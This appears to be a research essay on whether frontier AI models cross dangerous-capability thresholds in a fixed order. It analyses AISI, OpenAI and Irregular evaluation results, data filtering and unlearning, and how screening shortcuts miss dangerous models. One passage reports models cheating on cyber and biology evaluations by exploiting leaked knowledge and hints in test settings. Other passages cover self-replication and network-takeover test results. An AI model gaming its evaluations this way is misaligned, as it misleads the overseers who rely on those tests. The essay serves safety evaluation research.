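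WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, was scored so that a model looked safer the fewer questions it answered correctly. More capable models knew more about weapons, so their safety scores were worse and the correlation between safety score and capability was negative. Desai and colleagues later found that weapons knowledge also rose with general capability in newer models.

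The sample probably made the relationship look stronger than it would be among today's leading models. It ran from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and almost any two tests of knowledge will agree across a range that wide. WMDP also tests only what a model knows. The study is good evidence that stronger models rank higher than weaker ones on weapons knowledge, but it doesn't show how two equally strong models compare at hacking and laboratory work.

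The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is in a better position to find out whether systems rank similarly across domains. It has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, in cyber, chemistry and biology, and autonomy. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes trends and avoids comparing particular models or developers, so readers can't use it to calculate how similar the rankings are.

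It does allow a cruder comparison, between open-weight models and those with private weights. According to external data that AISI cites, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind overall at the end of 2025. In AISI's own cyber tests, they were six to ten months behind through most of that year, and AISI later measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag in cyber is close to the lag overall, so the two groups seem to rank in the same order on both. The order could still differ between domains within the leading group, where a developer has to decide which safeguards a new model needs.

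### How fast each domain advances

In AISI's tests, models reached expert level in biology and cyber at different times. Models first beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, and beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024. They didn't beat experts on troubleshooting questions that included images, such as a photograph of a petri dish, until mid-2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level cyber task, but the best models at that time completed only half of the apprentice-level tasks.

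The biology and cyber tests differ too much to show that biology is more than a year ahead. The biology tests are mostly questions, while the cyber tests require a model to carry out a task with tools. They also define "expert" differently. The biology experts mostly had PhDs, and their average scores were often below 50%, while an expert-level cyber task typically calls for over ten years of experience. Within biology, the gap between written questions and questions with images is also more than a year, about as large as the gap between the two domains.

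Domains look more alike when the tests have a similar form:

| Tasks carried out with tools | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Below 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Below 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Self-replication tasks, such as obtaining computing power | Below 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

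All three rose from almost nothing to around half in about two years. These percentages depend on which tasks AISI included, so a rise of 55 points in one row isn't necessarily more progress than a rise of 41 in another. Performance also varied between the stages of self-replication. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

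AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time a human expert would need, which gives every domain the same unit. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months in cyber, and considered the pace similar in other fields, such as mathematics and programming. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time in cyber had fallen to 4.7 months. That change raises the implied yearly growth in task length from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

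Estimates that can change this much in three months don't reliably show that one domain is advancing faster than another unless they cover the same models and dates and allow the same amount of computing power. AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power during a test changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. It had capped the runs behind the 4.7-month estimate at 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes).

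The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol avoids most of these problems because it covers the same two models in both domains. It suggests that cyber capabilities advanced faster than biology capabilities in 2026, at least at OpenAI. A single step between two models may reflect OpenAI's training priorities as much as differences between the domains.

### Harder tasks passed before easier ones

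Irregular sorts the challenges in FrontierCyber by how difficult it expects them to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Across all possible pairs of one Medium and one Hard challenge, Astra failed the Medium one and solved the Hard one in about 27% of pairs, and did the reverse in 18%. Even when an Easy challenge was paired with a Hard one, it failed the Easy one and solved the Hard one in 14% of pairs.

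The difference between Medium and Hard could be due to chance. The two groups combined have fewer than 200 challenges, so a nine-point gap has a standard error of about seven points. The labels may also be wrong. If most models do better on the "Hard" challenges, swapping the labels would restore the order that a Guttman scale requires. But companies define tiers in advance, by what human experts consider difficult or dangerous, so they can't rely on an order found in later test results. If experts misjudge which attacks are hard for an AI model, a model that fails a test they consider easy may still succeed at harder ones.

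OpenAI's biology tests include a clearer mismatch between people and models. In ProtocolQA, the test-taker has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that aren't available online and mistakes that take hands-on experience to recognise. In each test, the company took the score of an expert at the 80th percentile as its indicative threshold:

| | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
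|---|---|---|
| Expert at the 80th percentile | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra, as recorded | 41% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct | 45% | 63% |

TroubleshootingBench was harder than ProtocolQA for the experts but easier for Astra, which crossed the TroubleshootingBench threshold and missed the ProtocolQA one. Different experts took the two tests (19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench), so differences between the groups may explain some of the contrast. Refusals can't explain the reversal, because Astra would have stayed below the ProtocolQA threshold even if every refusal had been a correct answer.

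The order held between tiers. With refusals counted as correct, Astra scored above the thresholds on three of the four tests for High biological capability and below them on all four tests for Critical. It came closest to a Critical threshold on the viral-shell test, where it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI describes the Critical thresholds as preliminary, and set them with help from surveys or other advice from outside experts. Astra's results fit the claim of order within a domain, but only a model that was unusually good at design and poor at troubleshooting would break that order, and Astra does not have that profile.

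AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one range, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

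A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a range modelled on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. No earlier model had solved Cooling Tower, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At that point, the only model that had solved the harder range had also solved the easier one.

The step counts within The Last Ones are weaker evidence of order, because each step depends on the one before it. Better evidence comes from another range, where AISI let models attempt each of the first three stages separately. Models increasingly completed the easiest stage, while success on the other two remained low.

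Some passes may not be genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks some of that score came from exposure to old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and succeeded with that. OpenAI also retired a biology test, partly because some versions of the model had worked out from the name of a computer setting that each question had exactly one correct answer. False passes can create apparent Guttman errors when the task is hard and hide real ones when it is easy.

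Most of these results are averages over many tasks. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, completed 53% of hacking challenges at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. We would expect this pattern in an ordered domain, but these averages don't show which tasks the model passed, or whether another model passed different ones. None of these publications from AISI, OpenAI and Irregular uses results on individual tasks to analyse how many abilities a dangerous-capability suite measures. The nearest item-level studies cover multiple-choice questions, such as those in WMDP, and safety benchmarks such as HarmBench, where refusals affect the results.

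### Five releases rated in four domains

Ratings are much coarser than task results, but OpenAI once published them in a form that suits a scalogram. Under the first version of its framework, the company gave each model a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical in persuasion, autonomy, cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). None of these five releases reached High:

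| Release | Persuasion | CBRN | Autonomy | Cyber | Ratings of Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 4 |
| o3-mini | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | 2 |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | 2 |
| GPT-4o | Medium (borderline) | Low | Low | Low | 1 |

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) gives the ratings for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and its *GPT-4o System Card* gives those for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated o3-mini in January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and GPT-4.5 in February (OpenAI, 2025). The row for o1-preview and o1-mini relies on Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?*, a news report about their system card.

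There are no Guttman errors, because a release with a Medium rating in any column also has one in every column to the left. Here are the observed and expected errors for each pair of domains:

| Pair | Observed errors | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN and autonomy | 0 | 0.4 |
| CBRN and cyber | 0 | 0.2 |
| Autonomy and cyber | 0 | 0.6 |
| All pairs | 0 | 1.2 |

H is 1. Persuasion contributes nothing to this result because every release reached Medium. For the other three domains, chance alone would produce a perfect pattern 24% of the time. Without the second-hand row, H stays at 1 and this probability rises to 25%. If we count GPT-4o's borderline rating as Low, H is still 1 but the probability falls to about 5%. Because the probability depends so much on one borderline rating, the result is weak evidence of a general order.

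Improvement over time is a bigger problem. If each new model from a company is at least as good as the last in every domain, then once one model crosses a threshold, all later models cross it too. Any model that crosses a later threshold must also have crossed the earlier ones, so there can be no Guttman errors, even if the domains are unrelated. For example, if a company's models crossed a threshold for chess in 2024 and one for cooking in 2025, they would form a perfect scale.

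GPT-4.5 is the only release in the table to which this objection does not apply. It came out after the other four, but OpenAI found it weaker than deep research, o3-mini and o1 on most of the framework's tests. METR rated it between GPT-4o and o1 on autonomy and AI research tasks. A weaker model could have lost any of the Medium ratings, and GPT-4.5 lost the two on the right, as the order predicts. If its two remaining Medium ratings had fallen at random among the four domains, the chance of this result would have been one in six.

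GPT-4.5's ratings fit a model with a different balance of strengths as well as they fit a weaker model on a single scale. OpenAI described it as its largest and most knowledgeable model, and distinguished it from its reasoning models, which specialised in science and mathematics. GPT-4.5 kept its ratings in persuasion and weapons planning, which draw on knowledge and writing, but fell short in cyber and autonomy, which require long tasks with tools. The table contains no model with the opposite balance, strong at hacking and poor at biology, which would break the order. Even o3-mini, a small, fast model that was especially good at coding, reached Medium in CBRN.

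The thresholds also differed in how much they required. A model reached Medium in CBRN if it could help experts with operational planning for a known biological threat. To reach Medium in cyber, it had to make a sufficient advance in exploiting real flaws, and GPT-4.5's results on the hacking challenges didn't qualify. If OpenAI had required models to solve only half of the high-school challenges, GPT-4.5 would have reached Medium in cyber but not in autonomy. Depending on the other models' results, either cyber would then have come before autonomy or the table would have contained a Guttman error.

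OpenAI stopped publishing ratings of this kind in 2025, when the second version of its framework dropped the Low and Medium levels. In the first system card under that version, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of the three remaining domains. Models that might once have had different ratings now all count as below High.

### Crossings since 2025

Since then, OpenAI's models have crossed three thresholds:

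| Date | Model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | High in cyber |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber |

The date for High in cyber is the least certain. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for this level, and says the approach came from GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and the next month it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

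Biology reached Medium and High before cyber did, but cyber reached Critical first. Cyber went from High to Critical in about seven months, while biology had been at High for almost 14 months by September 2026 without reaching Critical. A fixed sequence of thresholds could still describe this history if it placed Critical in cyber before Critical in biology. But it would be a mistake to treat biology as the leading domain at every tier and rely on it for early warning about cyber.

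Several of these dates show when OpenAI became cautious, which may not be when a model gained an ability. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. It still called Astra's rating precautionary and said laboratory studies might change it. If OpenAI was more cautious about biology than about cyber, biology would appear to have crossed the threshold first even if the two abilities had arrived together.

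The evidence for the Critical rating in cyber is more direct, though testers got different results. In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system. It needed 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and databases, but none on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 assistant agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet, which may explain the difference. A stricter reading of "hardened" could have delayed the Critical rating.

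Anthropic's most recent crossing was in a different domain, automated AI research. On November 10, 2026, the company disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for this capability. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

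Both statements can be true because Anthropic can meet the threshold through faster AI progress even if no model could replace its research staff. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing them. Progress is fast enough if the company observes or expects its pace to double, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier rate. Because a company can cross this threshold through its rate of progress, without any individual model passing a test, the crossing has no natural place in a scalogram with models in the rows.

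It is also hard to date when Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold. In August, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the confidential version of Anthropic's report, calculated 1.97 from its figures and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Depending on whose judgement we accept, Anthropic crossed its threshold before or after OpenAI's Astra reached Critical in cyber.

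OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI research thresholds measure different things, so it is hard to compare the order in which the two companies have crossed their thresholds. OpenAI has reached its highest cyber tier, while its best-tested model remains below High in AI research. Anthropic has reached its AI research threshold, and its policy has no separate threshold for cyber. OpenAI's High tier requires models to have the effect of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, while one way to reach Anthropic's threshold is through faster progress across the whole company. A company could have such assistants and still be held back by a shortage of computing power. It could also double its pace with models that fall short of a good engineer in some respects. Google DeepMind's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels set thresholds that differ from both companies'.

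The published ratings therefore don't establish whether the three companies' models cross capability thresholds in the same order, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's orders appear to differ. An outside tester could find out by rating all three companies' models against the same thresholds. Models that are much stronger in some areas than in others would be the most informative, because a series of models that improve at everything will fit almost any order.

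## Why capabilities rise together and what pulls them apart

Most capabilities have improved together in past models, but scores alone can't show whether progress in one domain causes progress in the others. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers improve them all together because customers want models that can do many things.

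If the link between capabilities is contingent, a developer could change the training to produce a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology, but nobody could build such a model if the link is deep.

### Why scores look alike under both explanations

A simple formula covers both cases:

Ability in domain k = s × G + t × Eₖ

G is the training that all domains share, Eₖ is the training aimed at domain k, and s and t measure how much each kind helps. In the deep world t is 0, and in the contingent world s is 0. Suppose a company doubles its general, biology and cyber training with every release. Biology and cyber ability then rise in perfect step in either world, so a factor analysis finds one factor.

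Some AI systems have gained a single capability, and others have gained many together. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained mainly to predict the next word of web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the "Claudiness" component, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since in a deep world they would gain little by buying data for each industry. But Epoch points out that training on such data could also improve other skills.

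Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks where the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions look more common than they are. A more direct test is to change the training for one domain, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting models.

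### Removing dangerous material from training

Several research groups have run this experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped documents containing two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text instead, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) worked with four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language.

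| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Removed domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Chance level on biology questions without answer options | No loss observed |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | About chance on two medical exams | Biology slightly lower, other subjects unchanged |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | A loss that grows with model size | Little loss |

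O'Brien and colleagues left out the answer options because the options can reveal which answer is correct. On the public biology section of WMDP, which has four options per question, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

The separation grew with model size. When Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases about medicine, their largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on specialist text mostly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text. As models and training sets grow, more of their improvement depends on specialist material. All these models are tiny compared with the most advanced ones, so the trend may not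 continue.

The losses also lasted through some further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. The protection is still limited, because one such run costs only about $50 in computing, according to an estimate in Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

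Filtering can leave two models with the same general score but very different abilities in biology, so a general index no longer reliably predicts biology ability. It can also break the order across domains. Roland and colleagues built a model with a small extra module for each of the four domains. Text from a domain always trains that domain's module and only sometimes trains the shared part of the model. Switching a module off removes most of the model's specialist ability in that domain. The four switches give 16 combinations, including one with virology but not cybersecurity and one with the reverse, so no fixed sequence of domains can describe models built this way. The researchers could also turn a module up gradually, restoring the ability to its normal level without changing general performance.

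The order of tiers within a domain can also fail, because a model trained on filtered data lacks some facts but can still use them when they are supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of research papers, and filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A filtered model might therefore fail a lower-tier test of knowledge but pass an upper-tier task that comes with a search tool. They note that such a model may add little danger, because a person could run the same search. That is less reassuring if the task also requires long work that the person couldn't do alone.

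### A partial separation in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to separate from general ability because it overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can now download. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security content in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at practice tasks. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept general coding tasks.

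It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
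| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved Kimi from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it. But it cancelled only 17% of the improvement since Kimi K3, or 27% on the log-odds scale that item response theory uses, where gains near 100% count for more.

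General coding practice probably explains much of what survived, but the filter may also have missed some security material. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data, filtering worked so poorly that their models did as well in the removed domains as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

Kimi K3.1 Pro remained strong at both programming and hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June, and AISI thinks open-weight models still lag in cyber by about as much as before.

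The removal therefore weakened the link between hacking and general ability but did not eliminate it. Moonshot's comparison covers only one kind of hacking task, so it can't show whether the order of capabilities changed within cyber or across domains. Further training on security material would probably close the gap, since researchers have easily reversed larger losses in small models.

### Unlearning

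Unlearning methods try to remove an ability after a model has acquired it. They can separate capabilities as much as filtering does, but the separation disappears much faster.

Rathi and Radford applied an unlearning method called RMU to their 1.8-billion-parameter model. At first, it did much worse on medical text than the models trained on filtered data, but it needed less further training to catch up with an ordinary model. The model trained without medical words and phrases needed 13 times as much, and the one trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much. Roland and colleagues found that training on just 512 passages from a removed domain mostly reversed the effect of another unlearning method, MaxEnt.

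Even harmless training can restore a suppressed ability. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and it initially worked about as well as filtering. When they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. Someone who adapted a circuit-broken model for office work could restore its biology ability without meaning to.

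Unlearning breaks the link between a model's biology score and its general score, but often only until the model is trained again. Its effect on the order of capabilities within a domain depends on the method. Circuit breaking stopped models from using biology facts in an abstract they had just been given, so it lowered scores on both the knowledge test and its open-book version. Further training combined with access to the abstracts defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

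### Specialised reinforcement learning and copied outputs

Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once and reports consistent gains in every one. Both of Epoch's explanations predict this result. To tell the two explanations apart, Moonshot would have had to train on only some of the domains and measure progress in the rest.

The hacking results come closer to such a test, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Moonshot also removed security content from the earlier stage of training at the same time. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. But the original mix included security tasks, so some of the ability may have come from direct practice.

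Differences between developers roughly show how far models can specialise. Claude's lead in software and lag in mathematics are small compared with the progress between model generations, and the lag may be closing. A developer can apparently reduce such a gap by training on the neglected skill. GPT-6 Astra made large gains in cyber, while its scores on pathogen questions stayed flat. Specialised training could also explain this difference, but OpenAI's results don't identify the cause.

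Gaps like these mainly make the order across domains less reliable. If a model is close to thresholds in two domains, a modest shift in training could determine which it crosses first. Specialised training seems less likely to change the order within a domain, unless the practice tasks cover only advanced skills.

Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, could have a similar effect. A model that copies answers from one that refuses to hack would get little practice at hacking, even as its general scores rose. The Decoder links distillation to Kimi K3, which lagged well behind leading US models in cyber capabilities. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused its developer, Moonshot, of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. But Kimi K3's lag fits the gap AISI had already measured for other open-weight models, so distillation isn't needed to explain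 it.

### Narrow scientific models

Capabilities separate most in models built for one field. ESM-2, a family of protein language models, learns to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. Researchers can use it to predict how a mutation will change a protein, but it can't answer a question in English or write a program. It has no meaningful position on an index of general benchmarks and wouldn't gain one from more training on proteins.

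Such models are counterexamples to all three claims about order. A narrow biology model could approach a biology threshold without any cyber ability, and its general score would not predict this. Like the genomic language models that CSIS describes, it could also come closer to the upper biology tier than to the lower one.

Abilities can separate even within a narrow model. Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's ranking of mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral training data and by 0.071 without it. Models trained without viral data therefore kept 36% of the improvement on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%) and 99% of the improvement on other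 proteins.

The effect of filtering also differed between virus families. In the largest model, it lowered the average correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Models trained without some of the families mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on the rest. A single virology score would hide these differences, and there is no reason to expect every model to learn the families in the same order.

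Further training on the missing proteins undid this separation, and restoring the largest model's performance took less than $80 of computing. Even training on data that the filter had allowed through, laboratory results for non-viral proteins, closed 63% of the original gap on viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved, however, and stayed ahead.

### When a past correlation would not hold for the next model

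These experiments suggest that both s and t in the formula are above zero. General training helps in every domain, and specialist training adds something that general training can't fully replace, though how much it adds depends on the ability. About a quarter or less of Kimi's recent gain in hacking depended on the security data that Moonshot removed, while nearly two thirds of the protein models' gain on viral mutations depended on viral data. The two measures are too different to compare precisely, but they fit the expectation that an ability is easier to separate when it relies on specialist facts or data than when it relies on skills that developers want to keep.

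A correlation between biology and general scores is least reliable when a developer changes the training data. If past models were all trained on similar web text, their scores can't show what happens when a company removes virology or buys a large set of laboratory data. This problem may grow with model size, since filtering the training data had stronger effects on larger models in all three studies that varied model size.

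The correlation can also fail after testing. If a developer has used unlearning to suppress an ability, further training may restore it while barely changing the model's general score. Adding a search tool can have a similar effect on a model that lacks the relevant facts but can use them.

Finally, if Epoch's contingent explanation is even partly right, capabilities rise together partly because developers pay to improve all of them. A developer that runs short of money, or whose customers mainly want one skill, could stop paying to improve the others. Its next model might then improve sharply in cyber and barely in biology, even if every earlier model had improved in both.

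## What threshold policies lose when capabilities diverge

A developer that thoroughly tests every model in every domain loses nothing when capabilities diverge. But full testing is slow and expensive, so developers look for shortcuts. They may use a general score to choose which models to test, skip a hard test when a model has failed an easy one, or average results over domains. Governments look for even simpler triggers, such as the amount of computing power used in training. All of these rely on capabilities following some kind of order, and we can estimate how many dangerous models some of them miss when that order is imperfect.

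### Screening by a general score

If a developer runs its biology tests only on models whose general score is above a certain line, it will miss any model that scores below that line but exceeds the biology threshold.

In the simplest case, general scores and biology ability both follow a normal distribution, and both lines are at the median. If r is the correlation between the two, then

Share of dangerous models missed = arccos(r) ÷ π

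Here "dangerous" means above the biology threshold, and arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. To derive the formula, build both quantities from two unrelated normal variables, U and V, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

General score = U

Biology ability = rU + √(1 − r²) × V

Both quantities then have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. If we plot each model as a point, with U on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical axis, the points are equally dense in every direction from the centre. The share of models in any wedge from the centre is therefore the wedge's angle in radians divided by 2π.

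General scores rise in the direction (1, 0) and biology ability rises in the direction (r, √(1 − r²)). The angle between these directions is arccos(r), and so is the angle between the two median lines. The missed models fill one wedge between those lines, so they make up arccos(r) ÷ 2π of all models. Half of all models are above the biology threshold, so the missed models make up arccos(r) ÷ π of that half.

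With a correlation of 0.8, the angle is 0.64 radians and the share is 20%. Out of 200 models, 100 would be above the biology threshold, and the developer would never test 20 of them. The share grows if both lines are higher:

| Correlation | Lines at the median | Lines 1 standard deviation above average | Lines 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 19% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 27% | 41% |
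| 0.80 | 20% | 38% | 57% |
| 0.68 | 26% | 49% | 69% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 61% | 82% |

The last two columns come from the same normal distribution, but they need numerical integration because the lines no longer pass through the centre. Their values are higher because models with extreme biology ability usually have less extreme general scores. At a correlation of 0.9, models exactly two standard deviations above the mean in biology average only 1.8 above the mean in general ability, so most of them fall below the general line. Dangerous models are rarer when the line is high, but the developer misses a larger share of them.

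The row for 0.68 uses the median rank correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. That figure is too low for a good index, which averages out the peculiarities of single benchmarks. The loadings implied by Epoch's figures give a correlation of about 0.93 between general ability and ability in one category, and a missed share of 12% at the median. The correlation would have to be above 0.999 to reduce that share to 1%.

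The calculation also assumes that the developer measures both quantities without error and sets both thresholds at the same percentile. A lower threshold for the general score would miss fewer dangerous models but require more testing. The normal distribution leaves out specialised systems. A protein model such as ESM-2 can't take most general tests, so a general score would never trigger a biology test for it.

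The developer also has to measure the correlation among the models it will screen. Suppose general scores and biology ability correlate at 0.9 across all models, but the developer compares only leading models, whose general scores vary half as much. If biology ability still varies as much among models with the same general score, the correlation in this group falls to 0.72. The missed share at the group's own medians rises from 14% to 24%. A developer who took the correlation from a leaderboard of old and new models would underestimate the risk.

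### Skipping the harder test

A developer can use the same kind of shortcut within a domain. Suppose it gives all ten invented models task A, gives B only to those that pass A, and gives C only to those that pass B. It runs 22 tests instead of 30, but it misses that model X can do B, because X failed A, and that model Y can do C, because Y failed B. These two missed passes are the only Guttman errors among the ten models. The developer finds four of the five models that can do B and two of the three that can do C.

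For any pair of tests, the definition of H gives the share of missed models. The number of Guttman errors is (1 − Hᵢⱼ) × N × (1 − pᵢ) × pⱼ, and N × pⱼ models can pass the harder test. Dividing one by the other gives

Share missed = (1 − Hᵢⱼ) × (1 − pᵢ)

The last term, 1 − pᵢ, is the share of models that fail the easier test, and so the share of hard tests that the developer skips. If the developer skips half the hard tests and H is 0.5, a "strong" scale by Mokken's rule, the developer misses a quarter of the models that could have passed the hard test. To miss only 1% while still skipping half, the developer would need an H of 0.98. A very easy first test is safer. If 95% of models pass it, the developer misses at most 5% of the dangerous ones unless H is negative, but also skips only 5% of the hard tests.

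OpenAI ran both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench in its biology testing of GPT-6 Astra, which missed the threshold on the first but crossed it on the second. A developer who ordered the tests by human experts' scores would have run ProtocolQA first and, if they skipped TroubleshootingBench after that miss, would not have found that Astra crossed the second threshold.

Skipping tests also removes the evidence that would show whether skipping is safe. If a developer gives models the hard test only after they pass the easy one, its records can't contain any Guttman errors, however long it does this. H will be 1 even if the two abilities are unrelated, so the data will show the same perfect order as a chain of steps.

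### Averages and bundled safeguards

An average over domains can hide a model that is dangerous in only one. Take an invented model with these scores, where the threshold in every domain is 60:

| Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Persuasion | AI research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 48 |

The model is far above the cyber threshold, but its average is well below 60. Even a cyber score of 100 would leave the average below 60 if the other four scores averaged less than 50.

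If the threshold is 60 for both the average and each domain, a model whose five scores average at least 60 must score at least 60 in some domain. Averaging therefore never flags a model that is below the threshold in every domain, though it can miss dangerous models.

Suppose two domains correlate at 0.8 and each has its threshold at the median. About 40% of models are above both thresholds, 40% are below both, and 20% are above only one. For half of that last group, the average is too low to trigger anything. A policy that uses the average would therefore miss about 10 of every 60 models that have crossed at least one threshold, or 17%.

 

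So about 60% of models have crossed at least one threshold, and the average misses 10 of every 60, or 17%.

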